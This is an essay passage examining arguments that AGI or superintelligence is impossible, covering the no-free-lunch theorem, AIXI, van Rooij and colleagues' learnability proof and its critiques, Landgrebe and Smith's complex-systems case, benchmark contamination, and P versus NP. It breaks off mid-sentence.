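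Suppose the learner sees 0, 1 and 1. Two of the sixteen functions fit: "or", which is 1 when at least one bit is 1, and "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one bit is 1. At 11, "or" gives 1 and "exclusive or" gives 0, so either guess is right for one function and wrong for the other. The same is true for each of the eight patterns the learner might see, because each pattern fits exactly two functions, which disagree at 11. So a learner that copies the majority of the values it has seen is right for eight of the sixteen functions, and so is a learner that copies the minority or always guesses 0.

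More data doesn't help a learner predict values it hasn't seen if every function is equally likely. With ten-bit inputs and one-bit outputs, there are 1,024 inputs and 2¹⁰²⁴ functions, and a learner that has seen 1,023 of the values still predicts the last one correctly only half the time.

In podcast remarks quoted in *Response to Blake Richards*, the neuroscientist Blake Richards also used the theorem to rule out an AGI that is "literally good at anything". But he immediately added that the theorem covers all possible tasks, which is very different from any narrower set.

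The theorem holds because it gives every function equal weight. A world like that would be very strange, because nearly all functions have no pattern. Similarly, if we chose a million black or white pixels by tossing coins, the picture would almost certainly look like television static. Photographs are a tiny, highly organised fraction of all possible pictures.

A modest assumption about the function can let a learner beat the average. Suppose the two bits record whether a patient has each of two symptoms, and the function tells us whether the patient needs treatment. We can reasonably assume that an extra symptom never removes the need for treatment. Only six of the sixteen functions satisfy this assumption: "always 0", "always 1", "first bit", "second bit", "and" and "or". A learner that has seen 0, 1 and 1 can then be certain that the value at 11 is 1. The rule "guess 1 if you have seen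 any 1, and otherwise guess 0" is right for five of the six functions and fails only for "and". The theorem still holds, so the rule must be right for eight of all sixteen functions, and therefore for only three of the ten that violate the assumption. Its failures on those ten don't matter if those functions never arise.

A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some answers over others that fit the data equally well. No learner can generalise without one. Image-recognition programs, for example, often use convolutional neural networks, whose design assumes that a pattern such as an edge means much the same thing wherever it appears in a picture. People have inductive biases too, and the theorem applies to them as much as to machines, so a person asked about all sixteen functions would also be right half the time.

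A bias that suits most problems can be useless for others. For example, a light might be on exactly when an odd number of switches in some hidden subset of *n* switches are on. People usually train a neural network by adjusting its numbers, step by step, in whatever direction reduces its errors. *the subset parity learning problem much more than you wanted* describes a theorem showing that networks trained this way have practically no chance of predicting the light with more than 51% accuracy when *n* is large. The result doesn't depend on any unproved assumption about P and NP.

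Yet the problem is easy for a learner with a different bias. With three switches, let *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃ each be 1 if the corresponding switch belongs to the hidden subset and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the light is on for the setting 110, on for 011 and off for 111. Then *a*₁ + *a*₂ is odd, *a*₂ + *a*₃ is odd and *a*₁ + *a*₂ + *a*₃ is even. The only solution is that the subset contains just the first and third switches. This method, called Gaussian elimination, works quickly even for thousands of switches and needs little more than *n* examples. So one learning method may succeed on data where another fails.

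### AIXI

The mathematical agent AIXI, which Marcus Hutter described in 2000, has a bias meant to suit every world that a computer could simulate. AIXI considers all the programs that might be generating its observations and discards those that conflict with what it has seen. It gives each remaining program a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length in bits, so a program ten bits longer gets about a thousandth of the weight. It then chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No agent does better on average under this weighting, though the weights depend somewhat on the programming language used to measure length.

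No computer can run AIXI, because that would require knowing what every program eventually outputs, which would include solving the halting problem. But in 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues published an approximation that considers a restricted class of models and samples possible futures instead of examining them all. It learned to play noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a small version of Pac-Man without being told the rules. This is a long way from AGI, and few people expect AGI to come from that design. Still, nobody could have predicted how well the approximations would play from the fact that AIXI itself is impossible to build.

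### The AI-by-Learning problem

AIXI also illustrates a more serious worry than the no-free-lunch theorem. Even if some program captures the world's structure, finding it could take far too long. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove this about human cognition. It concludes that AGI is not inevitable, and that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", with an astronomically small chance of being anything like a human mind.

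Iris van Rooij is a cognitive scientist at Radboud University. Unlike Lucas and Penrose, she and her five co-authors accept for the sake of argument that human thinking is a form of computation. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Ingenia can draw error-free examples of what people do in different situations and can use any existing or future learning method. They also assume that some program that behaves suitably exists.

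Ingenia's task is the AI-by-Learning problem. Given a number *K* and a way of drawing samples from a distribution 𝒟, the task is to find a program, at most *K* bits long, for an algorithm *A* such that, with probability at least δ(*n*),

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*).

The symbols have the following meanings:

- 𝒟 is a distribution of pairs (*s*, *b*), each made up of a situation *s* and a behaviour *b* that people might show in it. The probability on the left is for a new situation drawn from 𝒟.
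- *n* is the number of bits needed to describe a situation.
- *A*(*s*) is the algorithm's response to situation *s*.
- *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ is the set of those that people might show in *s*. The bars count the members of a set, so |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| is the success rate of someone who picks behaviours at random.
- *K* is the amount of memory available for the program.
- δ(*n*) and ε(*n*) may be small but must not be negligible. For some fixed power *d*, each must be at least 1/*n*^*d* once *n* is large enough.

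These requirements are extremely weak. Suppose that a situation takes 1,000 bits to describe and that people might give 10 of 1,000 possible responses. Random choice then succeeds 1% of the time. If *d* is 2, Ingenia needs an algorithm that succeeds 1.0001% of the time, and only has to find one in one attempt out of a million. It would be remarkable if nobody could do even this with perfect data on human behaviour.

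### The reduction from Perfect-vs-Chance

van Rooij and colleagues argue by contradiction. They show that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would also solve a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which other work had already shown to be hard.

In Perfect-vs-Chance, we receive random examples (*x*, *y*), where *x* is a string of *n* bits and *y* is a single bit. We also receive a number *k* and a promise that one of two cases holds:

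- **Perfect.** Some efficient program of at most *k* bits always gives the correct *y*.
- **Chance.** Every program of at most *k* bits is right with probability at most 1/2 + 1/2^(*n*^(1−*c*)), where *c* is a constant between 0 and 1.

If *n* is 1,000 and *c* is 0.1, the extra term in the chance case is smaller than one part in 10¹⁵⁰, so the best program is no better than a coin for any practical purpose. The problem is to determine which case holds. The reduction goes as follows:

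1. Suppose that Ingenia has a fast method for AI-by-Learning.
2. Treat each *x* as a situation and each *y* as a behaviour, so that there are only two possible behaviours, and set *K* equal to *k*.
3. Run Ingenia's method many times on these examples, and test each resulting program on fresh ones.
4. If the best program is right noticeably more than half the time, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

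No program of the permitted length can pass the test in the chance case. In the perfect case, a good program exists, so each run of the method has a non-negligible probability of finding one that passes, and enough runs will almost certainly find one. The procedure is fast because the number of runs and tests stays manageable.

In *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022), the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that telling the two cases apart is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. A fast method for AI-by-Learning would therefore yield fast methods for all those problems. To rule this out, van Rooij and colleagues must assume that some of those problems have no fast algorithm, even one that may use random numbers and occasionally make a mistake (written NP ⊄ BPP). Most experts believe this, but nobody has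 proved it.

In Hirahara's perfect case, the correct rule has the same form as the light with the hidden subset of switches. Hirahara points out that Gaussian elimination easily finds a rule of this form that fits the examples. The hard part is deciding whether some much shorter program computes the same thing. Recording which of *n* switches belong to the subset takes *n* bits, so his cases are hard only if the length limit is too tight for that. The whole program must then be shorter than the description of one situation. With a slightly larger memory, Ingenia could learn these functions almost perfectly. Real language models, by contrast, are far larger than the texts they process.

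This doesn't mean that learning is always feasible. If each *y* were produced by encrypting *x* with a good cipher and a secret key, no feasible learner of any size could predict *y*. Hirahara notes that cryptographic assumptions already imply that some learning problems are hard even without a tight limit on the program's length, but that there is a fundamental obstacle to proving them NP-hard. Van Rooij and colleagues could therefore base a similar theorem on cryptographic assumptions. It would show that no fast method learns from every distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, but Ingenia was trying to learn from only one such distribution.

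### Guerzhoy's objection

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) argues that the proof fails at this point. The critique has since appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which also published the original paper.

He objects that 𝒟 stands for two different things. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce 𝒟 as the distribution of human behaviour. In the reduction, however, the examples come from Perfect-vs-Chance, and 𝒟 can be any distribution that a computer can sample in a reasonable time. Ingenia's method only had to work on human behaviour, so it may fail on examples that have nothing to do with people. If it fails, step 4 gives no reliable answer and the contradiction doesn't arise.

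The appendix to the original paper avoids this by requiring the method to work "regardless of the distribution". Guerzhoy agrees that the proof can then work, but the problem becomes one of learning arbitrary tractable functions from examples and is no longer about human-like AI. Computer scientists have known since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984 that some tractable functions are not learnable.

Guerzhoy shows that the argument, if it were sound, would also rule out image classifiers that already exist. ImageNet is a collection of more than a million photographs, which people have sorted into categories such as "tabby cat" and "fire engine". Suppose ImageNet replaces human behaviour in the proof, so that *s* is a photograph and *b* is its category. The proof still applies, because all it assumes about 𝒟 is that a computer can sample it efficiently. It would therefore show that nobody can train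 a program to classify these photographs even slightly better than chance. But in 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a neural network that picked the right category out of 1,000 more than half the time.

Guerzhoy grants the remote possibility that classifying ImageNet is intractable and that engineers succeeded anyway, so he also offers an easier task, learning whether the average brightness of an image is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. This is plainly learnable, yet the same substitution would "prove" that it isn't.

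Human behaviour has a lot of structure too. Chess players make legal moves, writers mostly produce grammatical sentences, and the scenes people respond to have the regularities of natural images. The condition that a computer can sample 𝒟 efficiently excludes very little by comparison. It allows a world, unlike ours, in which people answer every question with the output of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input into digits that look random. Ingenia would fail in that world.

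van Rooij and colleagues describe their theorem as a reliable lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, because they gave Ingenia clean data and a very low bar. As Guerzhoy replies, they made the task easier in those respects and harder in another, by requiring success on every distribution. The result could therefore be much harder than the real task, and it provides no lower bound.

His objection seems to me decisive against the proof, and children make the same point in another way.

 

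If thinking is computation, a child's brain is a learning method that produces human behaviour in practical time from limited data. The theorem covers every possible method, so if it applied to human behaviour in particular, it would also show that children can't learn to behave like people. Children do learn this, because evolution gave them biases that suit the task, and the theorem doesn't rule out engineers finding suitable biases too.

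Guerzhoy makes a related argument from evolution. Physical processes on Earth produced organisms that use language, so if producing such organisms is intractable for any physical process, then either P equals NP or an exponentially unlikely event happened here. This counts against the idea that creating human-level minds is physically impossible. It is weaker against a forecast about the next few decades, since evolution took billions of years across a whole planet and did not involve learning from records of human behaviour.

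### Can anyone repair the proof?

A repaired proof would need a mathematical description of human behaviour, and nobody has one. Guerzhoy also points out that any real learning method has inductive biases, which may suit human behaviour even if a blind search through all programs would be hopeless. Convolutional networks did well on ImageNet partly because their biases suited photographs. A proof would have to show that engineers could not find any bias that suits human behaviour.

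Another approach is to look for human behaviour that is unlearnable. Van Rooij and colleagues mention that people can, in principle, compute any computable function with pen and paper. If so, human behaviour might include the functions that cannot be learned. For example, a person can encrypt a message with a one-time pad, a secret list of random numbers that the sender uses only once. No machine could predict the encrypted message without seeing the pad.

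But no human onlooker could predict it either, and Guerzhoy doubts that such failures are interesting. He adds that people have limited working memory and usually write down their intermediate steps, and that learning is easier if the data include those steps. If the data also include computer code for the algorithms that people carry out, the learning problem is very likely tractable.

Another difficulty for this approach is that the formula measures average success over situations drawn from 𝒟, so rare failures hardly matter. If people spent 1% of their time encrypting messages, a machine could fail in all those cases and still perform far above chance overall.

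A learner also doesn't have to reconstruct the process behind its data. *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026), argues that models cope with very complex sources by representing them as probabilities that a computer can calculate. Similarly, a weather forecaster can give a 30% chance of rain without tracking every droplet. The AI-by-Learning formula is even easier to satisfy, since it accepts any behaviour that people might show and doesn't require the machine to guess what a particular person will do.

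Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable. Good biases for building AGI might exist without anyone ever discovering them.

### The defence from tractability

In his critique, Guerzhoy cites a 2023 social media post in which van Rooij implied that it matters what kind of arbitrary distribution the proof uses. The proof covers only distributions that a computer can sample in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. This restriction is well motivated, because if human thinking is computation and people think fast enough for everyday life, then a computer can in principle sample human behaviour efficiently.

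In September 2026 van Rooij (2026), in *Computational complexity for hype immunity*, set out the underlying picture as a chain:

cognitive functions ⊆ tractable functions ⊆ computable functions.

The symbol ⊆ means that everything on its left is also included on its right, so whatever the mind computes is tractable, and whatever is tractable is computable. This is plausible, but it doesn't answer the objection. The theorem shows at most that some tractable functions are unlearnable. It doesn't follow that the mind computes any of them, just as it doesn't follow from some mammals living in the sea that any dogs do. A conclusion about minds would require showing that the unlearnable functions are among the cognitive ones.

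van Rooij and colleagues also have an argument about inevitability that is separate from the reduction. Anyone who says that the search for AGI is bound to succeed, they argue, must have a tractable procedure that provably finds it. This is a fair demand to make of someone who claims certainty. But engineers often succeed without a proof that they will, as Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton did in 2012, and most forecasts of AGI need only the claim that success is likely.

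Even if the theorem is correct, their predictions about existing systems go beyond it. They write that AI systems made by practical methods must fail to meet even Ingenia's low standard, and that apparent likeness to humans disappears under rigorous tests. Researchers have found many errors in AI systems that people wouldn't make. But a machine can make many such errors and still do slightly better than chance, which is all the formula requires. A language model that picks the next word of an ordinary sentence from tens of thousands of candidates is right far more often than chance. This doesn't refute the theorem, which concerns how the difficulty grows as *n* increases without limit. For the same reason, the theorem alone doesn't prove that a particular system must fail at a particular size.

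### Human-like and superhuman machines

Even if somebody repairs the proof, and no feasible method can learn to behave like a human being, machines might still far exceed us. Under the formula, a response succeeds only if it belongs to *B*ₛ, the set of things that people might do. A winning chess move that no human player would consider would therefore count as a mistake. So would responding to the Riemann hypothesis with millions of lines of Lean, which no unaided person would do.

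van Rooij and colleagues write of "human(-like or -level)" cognition, as if the two went together. Their theorem concerns likeness, while superintelligence is a matter of level. A machine could be hopeless at imitating people and still do better than they do at designing drugs, writing software or proving theorems.

Ingenia also learns only from examples of human behaviour, whereas real engineers can reward a program for winning a game, writing code that passes its tests or producing a proof that Lean accepts. None of these signals depends on what a person would have done. The AI-by-Learning problem doesn't include them, though learning from them might be intractable for some other reason.

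A sound theorem would matter more in fields where success depends on understanding people. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence includes social skills, and a machine that could predict human behaviour no better than chance would be a poor negotiator or teacher. Such a theorem would therefore be an obstacle to superintelligence in his sense, though it wouldn't affect most of science and engineering. A weaker theorem that ruled out only close imitation wouldn't be much of an obstacle even in negotiation or teaching. Human negotiators often misjudge one another, and a machine would only have to misjudge people less often to outperform them.

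Much of what van Rooij and colleagues say about cognitive science doesn't depend on the theorem. They warn psychologists against treating a machine as a model of the mind just because its behaviour looks human, since very different processes can produce the same behaviour. For example, they point out that many different sorting algorithms give the same result. We may learn nothing about how a filing clerk sorts names from a program that sorts a million in a second, but the program is still much faster than the clerk.

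## Landgrebe and Smith: the claim that minds cannot be modelled

Van Rooij and colleagues allow that some program behaves as people do, and their proof concerns the difficulty of finding it. Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue instead that computers can only run mathematical models, and that nobody will ever have an adequate mathematical model of a mind. In their 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, they even deny that any machine will ever match the general cognitive performance of a crow. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) restates the case and answers the main objections.

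Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An AGI would need an intelligence at least comparable to that of human beings.
2. The only way to engineer one is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. Computers run mathematical models, so an emulation requires a model that predicts how the brain and nervous system behave.
4. The brain and nervous system form a complex system, and so do the natural and social surroundings in which people act.
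5. Nobody can build an adequate model of a complex system.
6. So AGI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith call a model adequate if its errors are too small to matter for the purpose at hand. They call a mechanical clock a logic system because, although it is complicated, engineers can predict what it will do from the equations of physics. A complex system, in their sense, gains and loses parts, draws energy from outside, changes with its context and may react strongly to tiny differences in its starting state. All organisms are complex systems.

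Conversation is one of their main examples. In the book they argue that nobody could even begin to collect the data needed to train a neural network whose replies would suit any given conversation as a whole. ChatGPT appeared a few months later, and Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, remarks that it arguably gives such replies, although he denies that it understands them. The book's claim about training data concerned the replies, though understanding may matter for other reasons.

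### Ergodicity

The formal part of the 2026 paper concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic, with respect to some quantity, if the average over one very long run equals the average over all possible runs. For a quantity *X*(*t*) that varies with time, this means that as *T* grows without limit,

(1/*T*) ∫₀ᵀ *X*(*t*) d*t* → E[*X*],

where the left side is the average over time and E[*X*] is the average over all runs. Rolling a fair die is ergodic. One person who rolls it a million times will get an average close to 3.5, and so will a million people who roll it once each.

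Landgrebe and Smith's example of a process that isn't ergodic is a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters's *The ergodicity problem in economics*. Each coin toss multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 on heads and by 0.6 on tails. The average factor is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so the expected gain is 5% per toss. But in the long run a player gets about as many heads as tails, and one of each multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The typical factor per toss is therefore √0.9, or about 0.949, a loss of about 5%.

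Both figures are correct, because a few lucky players win enormous sums. If everyone starts with $100, the four equally likely results after two tosses are $225, $90, $90 and $36. The average is $110.25, yet three players in four have lost money. After 100 tosses the average is about $13,000, but the typical player has 52 cents left and only about one in seven is ahead.

Someone who knew only the average across players would expect to get rich but would probably lose nearly everything. Landgrebe and Smith see a similar danger in machine learning. Training makes a model's average error on past examples small, but that average reliably predicts future error only if future examples come from the same distribution. They argue that because people and their surroundings keep changing, no training data can adequately represent the situations in which a machine will later be used, so good results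 in training don't guarantee good results afterwards.

The lack of a guarantee doesn't show that the machine will fail. Nobody can guarantee that a doctor who learned from last year's patients will treat next year's correctly, but most doctors do quite well.

Non-ergodicity does not make a process hard to model either. A few lines of code can simulate the gamble, and logarithms make its outcome easy to forecast. The average logarithm of the factor, (ln 1.5 + ln 0.6)/2 ≈ −0.053, is the same over time as it is across players, and it correctly implies that a typical player loses about 5% per toss. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the example does not generalise to real complex systems, so their case has to rest on the other features of those systems.

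They also treat non-ergodicity as if it meant that future data will come from a different distribution, which is a separate matter. Suppose a drawer holds two bent coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that does so 10% of the time. In each run, someone picks a coin at random and tosses only that coin. This process isn't ergodic, because the share of heads in any run approaches 90% or 10%, never the overall average of 50%. Yet new runs come from the same distribution as old ones, and a learner that has seen many runs can quickly adapt to a new one. It should start by giving heads a 50% chance, then raise this to 82% after one head and almost 90% after three in a row.

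Language models adapt in much the same way. In *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models, on artificial sequences that included non-ergodic ones. The networks' errors fell as they processed more of each sequence, and with training they approached the best performance that theory allows. For example, if some texts are about Harry Potter and others are about Willy Wonka, a model uses the earlier words to infer which kind of text it is processing. This ability comes from learning to predict such data well. The result covers only new sequences from the same mix of sources as the training data, so it doesn't show that models can handle situations unlike any they have seen.

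In *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible*, Hanneke (2017) studies learning without assuming that data are ergodic or that their distribution stays fixed. A learner sees some inputs with the correct answers, then must give the answers for future inputs, and it can use those inputs to adjust its method as they arrive. Hanneke constructs a learner whose long-run average error approaches zero, whatever fixed rule links inputs to answers, for every input-generating process on which any such learner could achieve this. For some processes, no learner can. The same limit would apply to people who had only the same data, because Hanneke counts any mathematical function of the data as a learner, not just those a computer can run. The theorem assumes a fixed rule, however, and Landgrebe and Smith doubt that human behaviour follows one.

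### Neural networks and simulated brains

Landgrebe and Smith raise that doubt in answer to the universal approximation theorem. In 1989 George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, published proofs that neural networks with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. For every such function *f* and every tolerance ε > 0, there is a network *g* with

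|*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*)| < ε

for every input *x* in the region. If intelligent behaviour is a function from what people perceive to what they do, a large enough network could therefore represent it.

Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorem proves that a suitable network exists, not that training will find it. This is right, and the theorem alone doesn't show that AGI is possible. They also object that the theorem covers only fixed functions on bounded regions, whereas the real world keeps changing and producing new kinds of input. But a fixed function can produce changing behaviour if the situation is one of its inputs. For example, a fixed rule for reading a clock gives a different answer every minute. Similarly, a language model receives the conversation so far as part of its input.

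Another objection comes from physics. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every finite physical system, a claim now called the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle. The computer would have to be a quantum computer, because Deutsch showed that ordinary ones can't simulate quantum systems in the strict sense he intended. If the principle is true and the brain is a finite physical system, then a computer can in principle simulate a brain.

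Landgrebe and Smith are materialists. They point out that the principle is a conjecture, not a theorem. To use it, someone would also need the equations and exact starting state for about 10²⁶ interacting particles, plus a description of the brain's surroundings, and nobody can measure all that. They add that even an exact simulation would follow only one possible course of events, so it wouldn't predict what happens in an open environment.

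Nobody could collect measurements on that scale, but this is a practical obstacle. Landgrebe and Smith themselves say simulation may be possible in principle, even though the necessary models can't be obtained in practice. The point about prediction matters less, because a simulated person wouldn't have to predict the world any better than the original did. A perfect simulation of Einstein would still be a great physicist even though, like Einstein, it couldn't forecast the stock market.

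### Impossible or very difficult?

Landgrebe and Smith make a stronger claim in their book, where they say that they mainly use "impossible" in the mathematical sense and give the halting problem as an example. They also compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine. But perpetual motion would break a well-established law of physics, while no known law prevents matter from being intelligent, since human brains already are.

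Rapaport, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works, argues that Landgrebe and Smith offer no proof by contradiction like Turing's. They mostly go through the existing kinds of mathematical model and explain why each is inadequate for complex systems. Rapaport says this shows at best that nobody currently knows how to model such systems, not that nobody ever could.

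To rule out future methods, Landgrebe and Smith argue that such methods would require a discovery even more far-reaching than calculus. They say that leading physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg concluded that this discovery would never be made. Rapaport replies that this is an appeal to authority, and that people before Newton and Leibniz could have said the same about calculus.

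The book does contain one short deductive argument. A program running on a computer is a process in a logic system, so the model it implements can only be a model of a logic system. The philosopher Jonathan Simon answers in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (2024) that this confuses what a model is with what it represents. A weather program runs on very predictable chips but still models the weather.

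### Simon's reply

Simon nevertheless grants, for the sake of argument, that some complex systems can't be adequately modelled and that the brain is one of them. He then reconstructs two arguments that the brain is not a computer, by which he means that computation doesn't explain human-level intelligence. The "coping argument" is about the world around us:

1. No computer can adequately model certain complex systems.
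2. We cope.
3. If our brains are computers, we can cope only by adequately modelling some of those systems.
4. So our brains are not computers.

Simon objects that "cope" is ambiguous. If it means doing as well as we would with adequate models, he argues, then we don't cope. Nobody can predict whether it will rain on a particular street at three o'clock a month from now, so a traveller packs both suntan lotion and an umbrella. Most investors fail to beat the market. If "cope" means muddling through with rules of thumb, then we do cope, but a computer can also follow such rules without an adequate model.

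Landgrebe and Smith disown the coping argument, but they hold that people can respond adequately to new situations without any preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. However, people often respond badly to new situations, such as moving to a foreign country. To match us, a machine would only have to respond adequately about as often as we do.

The "emulation argument" is about the brain itself:

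1. No computer can adequately model certain complex systems.
2. Our brains are such systems.
3. If nobody can adequately model our brains, nobody can emulate them accurately enough in a computer.
4. If nobody can emulate our brains that accurately, they are not computers.
5. So our brains are not computers.

Here Simon distinguishes between copying a particular brain and building something of the same general kind. Forecasters can't predict exactly which houses a hurricane will hit, but they can simulate a realistic hurricane. Likewise, even if nobody could write a program that would make every choice a certain person will make, that person's brain might still be a computer. An artificial neural network is certainly a computation, and nobody can copy one exactly without knowing its parameters. If emulation only means building something with human-level intelligence, it may not require an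 exact model of anyone's brain.

Simon compares this with the SP-1200, a 1980s drum machine and sampler. It couldn't reproduce the tiny irregularities in a human drummer's timing, but musicians such as the Wu-Tang Clan made music with it. Someone who denied that this was music would have to explain why those irregularities are essential to music. Similarly, a machine may think differently from people and still be intelligent. He concludes that AGI and superintelligence remain possible.

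### Must a machine copy a brain to outperform it?

Even if nobody can ever model a brain, the argument fails unless emulating the brain is the only way to build an AGI. Landgrebe and Smith count a machine as an AGI if it copes with the problems in our surroundings about as adequately as we do. This definition doesn't say how the machine must work. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who said, "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly," and compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who argues that no ladder can reach the moon and forgets about rockets.

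Engineers don't always need a model that predicts what their creation will do. Simon mentions the Game of Life, in which a few simple rules turn squares on a grid on and off. In general, the only way to find out what a pattern will do is to run it. Before Anthropic trained Claude, nobody had equations that predicted what it would say. Anthropic built a training process, and Claude's abilities came from that process.

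Landgrebe and Smith would call Claude a partial model of a complex system, and they accept that partial models are computable. But they want self-driving cars, for example, to have the kind of reliability that only a mathematical proof provides. Rapaport replies that human drivers don't have it, and that what matters is whether the cars cause fewer serious accidents in total. A car with an imperfect model of traffic could be much safer than a person with a worse one. Landgrebe and Smith don't quantify how accurate partial models can become, so their argument doesn't limit how far machines could exceed us.

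Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge some superhuman machines. In the book they call DeepMind's victory at Go a "stunning achievement", but say the method works only in narrow settings with fixed rules. They are right that skill at one game doesn't imply general intelligence. But superintelligence could come from many different methods, and need not copy the brain.

### Benchmarks and contamination

Landgrebe and Smith think that rising scores on standard tests, or benchmarks, mean much less than they appear to, though many people take them as evidence that models are becoming generally capable. They cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. They are especially worried about contamination, which happens when test questions or answers get into a model's training data. When researchers hid the wrong options in multiple-choice questions, some commercial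 models could still guess them, which is hard to explain unless the test was in their training data.

Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. A model changes the code to fix a described bug or add a missing feature, and hidden tests check the result. The best score had reached 80.9% when OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced in February that the company would stop reporting scores on the benchmark. Engineers had reviewed 138 problems that an older model, o3, did not consistently solve, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. OpenAI also found that its own models, and those of Anthropic and Google, had memorised parts of the benchmark. Given only the identifier of one task, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the official solution, including the line numbers of the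 change.

Unfair tests can make models look worse than they are, while memorised answers can make them look better. One hidden test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that the problem description never mentioned, so it would reject a correct solution that used another name. A model may even pass such a test because it remembers the answer. The audit therefore shows that the score is a poor measure, but not that the models can't program. Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that the failures of benchmarks don't establish that AGI is impossible.

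They also mention that leading models scored only about 23% on a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, when it came out, though they note that its tasks are harder. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best result on the public part of the benchmark then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. But OpenAI also estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and it withdrew its advice to use the benchmark. Some of the broken tasks had tests so weak that incomplete solutions could pass, so the higher figure isn't very reliable either.

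Landgrebe and Smith predict that fair tests will show machines failing on "token sequences that are absent from their training material". In November 2026, Claude and Alpöge found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had proved before. Contamination can explain a high test score, but not this result, because the proof wasn't in anyone's training material.

Landgrebe and Smith could reply that Alpöge supplied the intelligence, or that mathematics in Lean has fixed rules and is therefore a logic system, unlike a playground full of children. With the second reply, they would keep their claim about social life but concede that their argument sets no limit on machines in mathematics, or in other work where a computer can check the answers.

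## NP-hard problems and the open question of P versus NP

A computer can often check an answer quickly even when it has no practical way to find one. Lance Fortnow, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of someone at Facebook looking for 300 users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 pairs. But no known method of finding such a group is much faster than trying every set of 300 users, and there are far too many sets to try.

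P versus NP is, roughly, the question of whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. Most computer scientists expect the answer to be no. Some people conclude that a superintelligence would get stuck on the same problems we do, and so could never get far ahead of us.

### P, NP and NP-completeness

An algorithm that takes *n*³ steps on inputs of size *n* runs in polynomial time, because the exponent is fixed, but one that takes 2ⁿ steps doesn't. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. In the Facebook example, the evidence is the list of 300 names.

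Every problem in P is also in NP, because anyone who can solve a problem quickly doesn't need evidence to check the answer. Nobody has proved whether NP contains any other problems. Fortnow's post and the latest instalment of Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, both appeared on 3 December 2026 and describe the question as open.

A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. The usual way to prove that a problem is NP-hard is to translate a known NP-hard problem into it. For example, an airline may want to know whether a plane can visit all *n* of its airports and return home, flying only on existing routes and landing nowhere twice. Richard Karp proved in 1972 that this type of question is NP-complete. It can be translated into a question about distances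 by setting the distance between two airports to 1 if a route joins them and 2 if not. The plane can make the trip exactly when some round tour of the airports has length *n*.

The travelling-salesman problem asks for the shortest round tour of a list of cities. A fast method for solving it would also answer the airline's question, which makes the problem NP-hard. Tens of thousands of other problems are equivalent to one another, meaning that a fast method for any one of them would give fast methods for all the rest.

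### The exponential-search argument

"If P≠NP, that holds for every possible reasoner," writes Raye, in *Universal Limits on Intelligence*. An argument against superintelligence that starts from this premise might go as follows:

1. Planning, scheduling and design include NP-hard problems, in which the number of possible solutions grows exponentially with the size of the problem.
2. If P ≠ NP, no algorithm solves an NP-hard problem in polynomial time.
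3. So every reasoner, however intelligent, has to search an exponentially growing space.
4. Exponential growth soon swamps any advantage in speed or cleverness.
5. So no machine can far exceed people at planning, scheduling or design.

Raye accepts something like the first four steps but not the fifth. He rules out omniscience but expects that better use of existing computers could produce "absurd amounts of knowledge".

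Step 3 doesn't follow from step 2, because an algorithm can be slower than polynomial but still much faster than exponential. For example, an algorithm that takes *n*^(log₂ *n*) steps isn't polynomial, since the exponent grows with *n*. But when *n* is 1,000, it takes about 10³⁰ steps, while an algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰¹.

Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed a stronger conjecture in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of whether some choice of true and false for each variable satisfies a formula such as

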